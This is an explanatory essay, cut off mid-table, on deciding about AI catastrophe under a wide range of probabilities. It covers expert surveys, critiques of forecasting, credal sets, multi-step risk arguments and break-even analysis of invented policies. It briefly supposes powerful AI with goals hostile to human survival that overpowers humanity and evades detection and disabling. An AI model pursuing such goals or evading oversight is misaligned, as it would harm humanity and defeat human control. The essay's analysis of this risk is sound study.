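# Deciding about AI catastrophe with a range of probabilities

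## Three responses to disagreement about the probability of AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence leads to the death of a large part of humanity or to people permanently losing control of their future. No such catastrophe has happened, but researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have estimated its probability, and their figures run from a small fraction of 1% to near certainty. This range makes decisions hard for people who have to act now, such as a legislator voting on a licensing law or a foundation choosing what to fund, because whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how likely the harm is.

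Some of the spread in estimates comes from differing definitions of catastrophe. The narrowest is human extinction. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about a wider outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints. This would presumably include a world where everyone survives but no human institution can overrule the machines. It would presumably also include the outcome that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano fears, which Chivers (2026),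 in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes as "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Other surveys define catastrophe by the number of deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it is an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Neither this definition nor the one based on loss of control contains the other, because mass deaths can occur without a loss of control and vice versa.

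The newest figures still differ widely. In the latest AI Impacts survey, answered in December 2024, the median researcher gave extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The Forecasting Research Institute put its mass-death question to a panel of experts in May and June 2026, and the median expert's answer for the period to 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Individual estimates differ much more than medians do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, which is about ten thousand times higher. These figures are second-hand and the events they refer to match only loosely, but differences in definition could hardly explain so large a gap.

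Nobody can calculate the probability of AI catastrophe from past frequencies, as an insurer does for car crashes, because there is no set of past civilisations that built advanced AI. A person who gives a probability is therefore reporting a judgement, and the three responses below differ on what such a judgement is useful for.

### Naming one number

The most familiar response is to state a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence need not be based on a frequency, but it must obey the rules of probability, so someone with a credence of 0.1 that catastrophe will happen must have a credence of 0.9 that it won't.

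One number is attractive because it can settle a choice. The expected value of an option is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If p(ω) is the probability of a state of the world ω, and f(ω) is what the option is worth in that state, then the expected value is

E(f) = Σ p(ω) × f(ω),

with the sum running over all the states. Suppose a ticket costs 40 pence and pays a pound if a coin lands heads. The buyer gains 60 pence on heads and loses 40 on tails. At a credence of 0.5 in heads, the expected value is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40, or 10 pence, and somebody who cares only about expected value buys the ticket. A legislator with a credence of 0.1 in catastrophe can treat a safety law the same way and count a tenth of the harm it would prevent against its cost. Some philosophers hold that rational choice requires a single credence for every claim that matters to it.

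A probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped to invent modern AI, told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said: "Nobody knows how to estimate it". He can sincerely hold both views, but when the 10% is quoted without the second remark, it looks the same as the 10% an engineer might compute for a pump with a long service record.

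### Refusing to estimate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They accept forecasting of AI risk as an academic activity, allow that it may help companies and other private decision makers, and largely agree that a person can assign a probability to a one-off event. But they think a state owes reasons to the people it restricts, and should not limit their freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the people and firms that stand to gain from those models. They say a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic among those affected,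 and that all three fail for AI.

An inductive estimate extrapolates from a reference class, the set of past events that the forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. For car accidents, the choice of class might shift the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, the candidate classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. None of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

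A deductive estimate starts from a model that both sides trust. This can work even for events without precedent, such as a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any observed. They can then use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate the size at which dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable law from which to extrapolate. The nearest attempts are guesses at how much computing power a human-level system would need, based on how much the brain might use. They don't estimate the chance of losing control of such a system.

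That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that participants in a large 2022 forecasting tournament still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of trying to persuade one another. They also argue that a good record is little reason to trust a forecaster about rare disasters, because errors about them take so long to affect the scores. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second greatly overstates the risk of rare disasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the scores to show this under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, the two standard ways of grading forecasts against outcomes.

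Those totals are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, the accurate forecaster would pull ahead after roughly a hundred thousand forecasts under the logarithmic score, about a thousand of them on events rarer than 1%. No one has a record even that long. A long record on other rare events, such as dam failures, would not show whether the skill carries over to AI.

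Critics sometimes make a cruder objection. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Taken strictly, the requirement would rule out every probability for a single event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, which neither rain nor a dry day would refute. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on this requirement.

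Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using any one number as a public justification is hard to answer, but it is weaker as a guide to what a government should do. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to permit AI development or restrict it, and permitting it makes sense only if the danger is small enough or restrictions would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is a judgement about probabilities. They defend treating permission as the default by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, and they recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. Someone who thinks that unrestricted development already endangers people who never agreed to it will put the burden elsewhere. Even if the evidence cannot justify 10% over 1%, a decision-maker may still be able to reject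 some probabilities while keeping many others.

### Holding a credal set

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the third response with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and at least two do not, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, though the sides you have seen might suggest 1/3. CSET recommends that analysts of AI risk report these lower and upper bounds, which it calls Belief and Plausibility, because ignorance matters more than chance in this field.

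A credal set generalises the idea to the set of all probability distributions that a person treats as reasonable given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one complete and precise set of opinions, and the committee as a whole represents one person's state of mind. A person's credences are precise if their credal set has only one member and imprecise if it has more.

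The range of an event is the lowest and highest probabilities that members of your credal set give it, also called its lower and upper probabilities. Suppose you have watched a coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads. Your credal set for it has one member, or near enough, which gives heads a probability of 0.5. Now suppose a second coin has never been tossed and may be bent in either direction to any degree. Your credal set for it has one member for each possible bias θ between 0 and 1, and that member gives heads probability θ, so the range for heads is 0 to 1. An event's range also determines the range for its opposite, so a range of 0.1% to 90% for AI catastrophe means a range of 10% to 99.9% for its absence.

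Expected values now also come in sets. For the member of the set with bias θ, the 40-pence ticket on the second coin has an expected gain of 100θ − 40 pence, which can be anything from −40 to 60. The expected gain is positive only for members above 0.4. A person with precise credences and no reason to lean toward heads or tails would usually settle on 0.5 for the second coin too, expect to gain 10 pence from either ticket, and be indifferent between them, but many people would rather bet on the coin they have watched.

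Defenders of precise credences reply that the difference shows up in learning. One more head barely moves a belief that rests on a hundred tosses, but it moves the belief about the untested coin a good deal. That is true, but both tickets are still worth 10 pence today, so it cannot explain the preference. A precise person also has to like one side of every bet, because a ticket with an expected value of 10 pence to the buyer has an expected value of minus 10 pence to the seller, and vice versa. Someone with a credal set can decline both sides.

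The idea is about a century old. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that new evidence can add weight to a probability without changing it. In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good was among those who explored how a person's incomplete comparisons between claims could correspond to many probability functions at once. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed credal sets and insisted that the interesting case is a belief that is itself unsettled, rather than a settled belief that a person cannot express precisely in numbers. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed the approach into a statistical theory.

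A range of probabilities differs from a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a sampling procedure that, if repeated many times, would produce intervals containing the true value about 95% of the time. Anyone can compute one for the coin with a hundred tosses. A range of 0.1% to 90% for AI catastrophe does not come from such a procedure, so there is no guaranteed rate at which such ranges contain the true value. There may be no true value. Walley distinguished cases where a correct probability exists but nobody knows it from cases where nothing determines one.

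A range is also not a probability distribution over the values between its ends. Somebody who gives every bias of the untested coin equal weight gets a credence in heads of exactly 0.5 and buys the ticket, which is the first response with a step added. Choosing weights also adds information you don't have. Suppose you know only that the yearly chance of catastrophe is constant and lies between 0.1% and 10%. This is equivalent to knowing that the average wait lies between 10 and 1,000 years. Weighting every yearly chance equally gives an average of about 5% a year, but weighting every waiting time equally gives about 0.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the general form of this argument to Chandler (2014).

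A person who accepts a range of probabilities still has to choose how to summarize it. A belief spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and 90% has a median of about 3% and a mean of about 13%. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the standard scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting the mean, while the median may be closer to what people usually call a belief.

The width of a probability range is an unreliable measure of how little evidence there is. Suppose two equally trustworthy witnesses have examined a coin, and one swears that it favours heads while the other swears that it favours tails. You have more evidence than you had before they spoke, but your range may be just as wide. Disagreement among AI experts may be more like this case than like that of a coin nobody has tossed.

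The two ends of a range also leave out much of what the credal set contains. When the untested coin could have any bias, the chance of heads ranges from 0 to 1, and the chance that two tosses land differently, which is 2θ(1 − θ) for a coin with bias θ, ranges from 0 to 0.5. If you then learn that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but have no idea which, the range for heads is still 0 to 1. But the chance that the tosses differ is now 0 under every member of the credal set, so a bet that they will match cannot lose.

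Ranges also lose information about how options compare. Suppose one ticket pays a pound if an untested coin lands heads, and a second pays a pound on heads plus a penny whatever happens. The first is worth anywhere from 0 to 100 pence and the second from 1 to 101, so the ranges overlap almost entirely. Yet the second is worth a penny more under every distribution in the credal set, so everyone should prefer it. With AI, the lost information can be what matters most. Two distributions may both give catastrophe a probability of 20%, while one implies that a pause in AI development would halve that figure and the other that it would raise it. A range for catastrophe alone doesn't show this difference.

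## Turning expert estimates and arguments into a range

A credal set has too many members to list and inspect, so in practice a decision-maker starts from something like a survey or an argument with several steps and works out the lowest and highest probabilities it supports. Analysts of AI risk seldom do this. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, they typically describe uncertainty in narrative or explore several scenarios, and their work is hard to use for setting risk thresholds or comparing policies.

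### Taking the spread of expert estimates

The simplest method is to ask many people and take the range their answers cover. A well-known source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and specialists in fields relevant to existential risk. They estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, answered dozens of shorter-term questions, and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

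The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI as Normal Technology* that the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, and the middle half ranged from about zero to 1%. The two groups also disagreed about risks other than AI. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others.

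The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on the question. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which includes disasters short of extinction. Their forecasts of extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed that AI as capable as people, or similarly transformative, would exist by 2070. In a follow-up study, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%.

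A range based on these figures depends on who counts as an expert. The AI experts' interquartile range is 0.25% to 12%, while the superforecasters' is roughly 0% to 1%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a news report from 2025 or later on a different study, puts the tournament's estimate of AI extinction near 3%. That was the AI experts' median, and the report omits the superforecasters' median, which was about eight times lower.

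Medians from newer panels also leave out much of the uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 medians of 2% for slow AI progress and 10% for rapid progress came from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed earlier forecasts from this panel and found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If two experts both answer 5%, but each considers anything from 1% to 20% reasonable, the spread of their answers is zero even though neither is sure of the figure.

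Close agreement can mislead in the same way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, and that newer models agreed more closely than older ones. But language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so agreement among hundreds of them may be little more evidence than one answer. Human experts who have read the same books and papers presumably have the same problem to a lesser degree. The study that IDM describes used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. This reduces pressure to conform, but it cannot make their evidence independent.

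It is also unclear why other people's disagreement should make you uncertain. The best argument that it should is that the tournament's two groups still disagreed at the end. If you cannot find the mistake in either view, picking a number between them would imply that you know more than you do.

The argument against taking the range from a survey is that a credal set should contain the probabilities that are reasonable given your evidence, whereas a survey records what other people believe given theirs. Some respondents may have answered carelessly or had a different event in mind. They are also a selected group. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people enter AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that the forecasting community overlaps with a movement concerned about existential risk. They think both facts push estimates up. If so, the whole range is too high,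 and asking more people from the same groups would not correct it.

The gap between the lowest and highest answers also tends to grow with the number of respondents, even if the evidence stays the same, because with enough of them somebody will say 0% and somebody else 99%. The range between the quartiles avoids this problem but excludes half of the respondents. If you adopted 0.25% to 12%, you would be treating a quarter of the AI experts as unreasonably worried and another quarter as unreasonably relaxed, without having looked at their reasons. A survey is more useful as a source of candidate probabilities, which you then have to check against arguments.

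### Multiplying ranges along the steps of an argument

Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: someone builds AI capable of overpowering humanity (A), this AI has goals that conflict with human survival (B), and nobody manages to stop it (C). Then

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A happens. If any value between 10% and 97% seems reasonable for each step, the lowest product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and the highest is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%.

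Each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, because steps can share causes. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail 1% of the time. If the same flaw causes all their failures, both fail 10% of the time, and multiplying 10% by 10% would understate the risk tenfold.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, applies the method to four ways humanity might escape destruction. The science may prove too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI, or humanity may ban the research. If such AI is built, its goals may keep it from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four escapes fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier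 escapes having failed.

If each of the four escapes has a 90% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If each has a 50% chance, the probability is 6.25%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. Two people whose estimates of the chance that each escape fails differ by a factor of nine therefore differ by a factor of 6,561 about destruction. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% is too optimistic, because each escape faces serious obstacles. A ban, for example, would need the agreement of countries that are racing one another. They argue that the probability of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will appear would have to be more than 75% confident that humanity would survive it to get a probability below 5%.

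They also consider a person who puts each escape's chance of working between 5% and 25%. Each escape then has a 75% to 95% chance of failing, so the range for destruction is 0.75⁴ to 0.95⁴, or about 32% to 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower end, which is the result for five escapes.) These figures aren't comparable with the tournament's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction.

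The number of steps in an argument affects the final range even when the evidence stays the same. With two steps, each between 10% and 97%, the range is 1% to 94%. With six such steps, it is 0.0001% to 83%. Anyone who splits a step in two should therefore give each part a narrower range. A step between 10% and 97% is equivalent to two equal steps of roughly 32% to 98.5%. Giving each part 10% to 97% instead would lower the bottom of the range without any new evidence.

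The range also depends on how the argument is framed. Suppose humanity has to get past three dangers in succession, and the chance of getting past each is between 10% and 97%. The chance of survival is the product of the three, so it ranges from 0.1% to 91%, and the chance of catastrophe ranges from 9% to 99.9%. The arithmetic is the same as for the first argument, but the low end for catastrophe is about 90 times higher.

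Leonard Dung, a philosopher who wrote a commentary on the paper, similarly argues that people who list ways to survive will probably miss some, which makes destruction look likelier than it is. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some hostile to human interests, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Adding a category for "everything else" does not help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. Listing ways to be destroyed has the opposite effect, since any that are missed make destruction look less likely than it is. Dung concludes that listing ways to survive gives an upper bound on the probability of destruction and listing ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound, and he recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

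In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle but doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness or a better party. If he stays away, it will probably be for a reason on the list. But we know why people miss parties from long experience, and we have no experience of civilisations surviving extremely powerful AI.

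Dung's bounds also protect only against missing stories. Being too pessimistic about a ban makes the product too high, which is harmless in an upper bound, but being too optimistic may make it too low to be an upper bound. Each step therefore still needs its own range. In a further criticism, Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the relationships between the four layers make destruction more likely than it first appears. He adds that any estimate is affected by uncertainty about which states of the world are possible and what the available options would lead to.

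Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, also assumes that every combination of values is reasonable. Sometimes optimism about one step is a reason for pessimism about another. Someone who thinks powerful AI is very hard to build may also think that, if it did arrive, it would take everyone by surprise. For example, a credal set for a two-step argument might have two members, one giving the steps 10% and 97% and the other giving them 97% and 10%. Each step has a range of 10% to 97%, but the product is 9.7% for both members, so the range for catastrophe is a single number. The extreme products are suitable bounds only if one person could sensibly hold all the optimistic values at once, and likewise all the pessimistic ones.

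Instead of multiplying ranges, some modellers put a probability distribution on each step, as *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends. Its main evidence is an environmental dispute in California, where a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and 20 of the 22 organisations involved came to support the same plan. But multiplying ranges also makes people state their assumptions. Spreading belief evenly and independently between 10% and 97% for each of three steps gives an average of 53.5% per step and an overall probability of about 15%, which is a single number rather than a range.

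### Separating evidence from ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a CSET brief, recommends asking experts for their probability of catastrophe, and also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty in catastrophe (C), certainty in no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is 1 − N, or C + I. For rolling a star on the brief's die with three hidden sides, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6.

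Lohn computes a probability from these numbers as C/(C + N), so very different answers can give the same probability. With C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, the probability and the plausibility are both 25%. With C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, the probability is still 25%, but the plausibility is 99.7% because there is little evidence either way. He applies this to the 22 people in the follow-up study, using 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics. Both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differed only over the evidence against it. He thinks they probably differed over both. The concerned group cited cases in which more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics expected sweeping changes to be slow.

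The method becomes harder to apply when several experts disagree. Lohn imagines two, one 15% confident of catastrophe and the other 20%. An analyst first has to interpret the remaining 85% and 80%. Suppose they are the experts' confidence that no catastrophe will happen. Then the weight on both experts being right about catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the weight on both being right about no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other two combinations are contradictory, and their total weight is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

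Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance. Belief is then 0.03, and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides what remains by 1 − 0.29, which gives a belief of 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. No ignorance remains, so plausibility is 0.042 too. Lohn also works through other interpretations of the same two experts:

| Interpretation of the 15% and 20% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
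|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Yager or Dempster | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but the experts share their evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

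The ranges in the first two rows share only one value, 0.32, which is the bottom of one and the top of the other. The difference between them depends on what the experts meant by the rest of their 100%, and a survey that asks for one number doesn't collect that information.

Dempster's result, 4.2%, is lower than either expert's figure because the rule in effect starts from even odds and treats each figure as independent evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had instead started at 1% and independent evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, combining that evidence would give about 81%. For experts who draw on the same articles, and so are not independent, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of their probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. Without the discount for reliability, it gives about 17%. Since AI experts have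 mostly read the same literature, logarithmic pooling is probably the better model for them.

Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, and that combining conflicting evidence can break this interpretation. For example, if one of the two experts means that the probability is exactly 15% and the other that it is exactly 20%, no probability satisfies both, so the combined numbers have nothing to bound. Lohn also acknowledges that some combinations have paradoxical results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion, but each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule combines these opinions into certainty that the patient has a tumour.

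For building a credal set, it is safer not to combine the experts. Each expert's belief and plausibility can serve as the ends of a range, and the set can include every probability in at least one of these ranges. With the 30% discount, the first expert's range is 4.5% to 74.5% and the second's is 6% to 76%, so the overall range is 4.5% to 76%. This avoids choosing a rule for combining them, but the analyst still has to supply the 30%, which is the only reason each expert's range is 70 points wide. Lohn allows that experts might report belief and plausibility less accurately than probabilities, since they have had less practice. He values the method mainly because it makes people say how much they don't know.

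### Drawing the boundary

All of these methods require someone to decide where reasonable probabilities begin and end. Critics of precise credences ask why a person's degree of belief should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. A range seems to face this objection twice, because both of its endpoints look arbitrary. Someone could ask why it starts at 0.1% and not 0.09%, and why it stops at 90% and not 91%.

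The ends of the range are partly a choice. The usual reply is that they are only approximate, so no decision should depend on their exact positions, but some decisions do. Each policy has a break-even probability, at which its expected benefit equals its cost. If a policy breaks even at 5%, it makes no difference whether the range starts at 0.05% or 0.2%. If it breaks even at 0.11%, the answer depends on where the range starts, and an analysis should say that the evidence has not settled the matter. Ranking the probabilities by plausibility would avoid a sharp boundary, but the ranking would also need to be justified. Using a single probability would not remove the problem, because its exact value can decide a close case just as arbitrarily.

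When deciding whether to pay for a precaution, it is usually worth taking extra care over the low end of the range. Lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01% divides the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe, as calculated at that end, by ten. Raising the high end from 90% to 95% barely changes the benefit calculated there, though it halves the chance of survival.

Extreme estimates call for the same judgement. A range of 0.1% to 90% leaves out both LeCun, at below 0.01%, and Yampolskiy, at 99.9%. Dropping a fixed share of estimates from each end makes the range depend on who happened to be in the sample. It is better to ask what someone would have to believe to hold the estimate. In the model with four escapes, 0.01% requires 90% confidence in each of them. A figure of 99.9% requires every escape to have at most a 0.1% chance of working, which is hard to defend. But this test depends on how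 the problem is broken down. Someone who thinks that humanity faces three dangers in succession, each with a 90% chance of destroying it, also arrives at 99.9%. An estimate should be excluded only if no reasonable breakdown leads to it.

Whatever the other choices, the ends of the range should not be exactly 0 or 1. If you multiply the probabilities of an argument's steps, a 0 for any step makes the product 0, however strong the evidence for the others. If you update by Bayes' rule, a probability of 0 or 1 also never changes, whatever you learn afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor note that under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0 to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty that no later success can offset.

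The range needs a definite lowest value above 0, such as 0.1%. If your credal set contained every probability above 0, each member would respond to evidence, but no finite amount of evidence would raise all of them above 1%, because some member would have started too low. For the same reason, the range needs a highest value definitely below 1. The sceptics in the follow-up study put the risk at 0.12%, so a floor of 0.1% keeps their view in the set.

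## Finding which policies a range of 0.1% to 90% rules out

Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe between 0.1% and 90%, a 900-fold range, can still decide on some policies. Each policy becomes worth adopting once the probability passes a certain level, and for some policies that level lies outside the range.

### The probability at which a policy pays for itself

Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, in any unit, and would happen with probability p if the legislature did nothing. The expected loss is then p × L. If a policy costs c and removes a share r of the expected loss, its expected net benefit compared with doing nothing is

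p × r × L − c.

A policy's expected net benefit is positive when the probability of catastrophe, p, is greater than the policy's break-even probability, c/(rL). Here c is the policy's cost, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and r is the share of that loss the policy would prevent. For example, a £20 smoke alarm that would save half the value of a £200,000 house in a fire breaks even at 20/(0.5 × 200,000), or 0.02%. A homeowner who thinks the chance of a fire is between 0.1% and 5% can buy the alarm without a more precise estimate, because even 0.1% is above the break-even probability.

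With a range of 0.1% to 90%, a policy that breaks even at 0.05% is better than doing nothing, because its expected net benefit is positive at every probability in the range. A policy that breaks even at 95% is worse than doing nothing, because its expected net benefit is negative throughout the range. If a policy breaks even between 0.1% and 90%, its expected net benefit is positive at some probabilities in the range and negative at others, so the range can't settle whether it is better than doing nothing. Few realistic policies break even above 90%, because they would have to cost more than nine-tenths of what they would save if catastrophe were certain. The range is therefore mostly useful for identifying policies that break even below 0.1%, which are better than doing nothing.

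The usual mathematics, set out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018), assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the decision. But a successful safety policy makes catastrophe less likely. Defining p as the probability of catastrophe if the legislature does nothing avoids this problem. The uncertain state is then "a catastrophe would happen if the legislature did nothing", which is true or false whatever the legislature goes on to do. The share r is the chance that the policy prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

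Someone who forecasts a 3% risk may be expecting governments to act, and might give a higher figure for a world in which they do nothing. One reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in AI as Normal Technology gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If we would almost certainly deflect it, the chance of an impact is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. The reader thinks the baseline is less clear for AI, because companies make their systems controllable in order to sell them, so a world without precautions is hard to imagine. A legislator can avoid most of this difficulty by taking "nothing" to mean no new law, with companies still taking the precautions they would have taken anyway. A range that comes from forecasts may still need to be a little higher, to allow for new laws that the forecasters expected.

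### A menu of six policies

In this invented example, a legislature can adopt only one of six policies, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The legislature can do nothing, require AI companies to report dangerous incidents to a regulator, or require them to meet safety standards before they release a system. It can also impose a partial slowdown by limiting the computing power companies use for training, or a long pause that stops the training of more capable systems for many years. The last option is a costly weak measure, such as licensing every business that uses AI. The costs include everything people give up, such as medicines that arrive later because AI develops more slowly.

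| Policy | Cost | Share of loss removed | Break-even probability | Expected net benefit at p = 0.1% | At p = 10% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | 0.05 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.05 | 9.95 | 89.95 |
| Safety standards | 20 | 40% | 5% | −19.6 | 20 | 340 |
| Partial slowdown | 90 | 56% | 16.1% | −89.44 | −34 | 414 |
| Long pause | 180 | 80% | 22.5% | −179.2 | −100 | 540 |
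| Costly weak measure | 30 | 10% | 30% | −29.9 | −20 | 60 |

Incident reporting breaks even at a probability of 0.05/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.05%. It is the only policy that breaks even below 0.1%, so it is the only one that is better than doing nothing at every probability in the credal set. No policy breaks even above 90%, so none is worse than doing nothing across the whole set. Comparing each policy with doing nothing therefore leaves the other four open, including the costly weak measure, which hardly anyone would choose.

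Here, the costs and effects of each policy are the same for every member of the credal set, and only p varies. No policy makes catastrophe more likely under any member, which is a strong assumption for AI that a later section discusses.

### Comparing the policies with one another

A legislature also has to compare the policies with one another, and for that it needs a rule. Maximality excludes an option only if one other single option has higher expected value on every member of the credal set. The rule permits everything that remains. In symbols, it excludes A if there is some B on the menu such that

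E_p(B) > E_p(A) for every p in the credal set,

where E_p is the expected value according to that member. Troffaes follows the version in Walley's work, and a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, tentatively traces the rule to Sen in 1970.

The rule is easy to apply to these policies because the difference in expected value between any two of them is a linear function of p. If one policy is better than another at both 0.1% and 90%, it is better at every probability in between.

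Incident reporting beats doing nothing by 0.05 at a probability of 0.1% and by 89.95 at 90%, so maximality excludes doing nothing. It also excludes the costly weak measure, because reporting removes the same 10% of the loss and costs 29.95 less. Comparing the weak measure only with doing nothing would not exclude it, since it is better than doing nothing at any probability above 30%.

The case for ruling out doing nothing is less secure. It depends on reporting being available, because every other policy is worse than doing nothing at 0.1%. It also depends on where the range starts. If it started at 0.04%, reporting would be slightly worse than doing nothing at that end, so doing nothing would be permitted again. But little is at stake, because a legislature that adopts reporting when there is no danger loses only 0.05 units.

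The other four policies all survive. To see why, take any two of them and divide the extra cost of the dearer one by the extra loss it removes. Standards cost 19.95 more than reporting and remove a further 30% of the loss, so they are the better choice when p is above 19.95/300, or 6.65%. The same calculation for each pair gives these results:

| Choice | Probability above which the dearer policy is better |
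|---|---|
| Reporting or standards | 6.65% |
| Reporting or partial slowdown | 19.6% |
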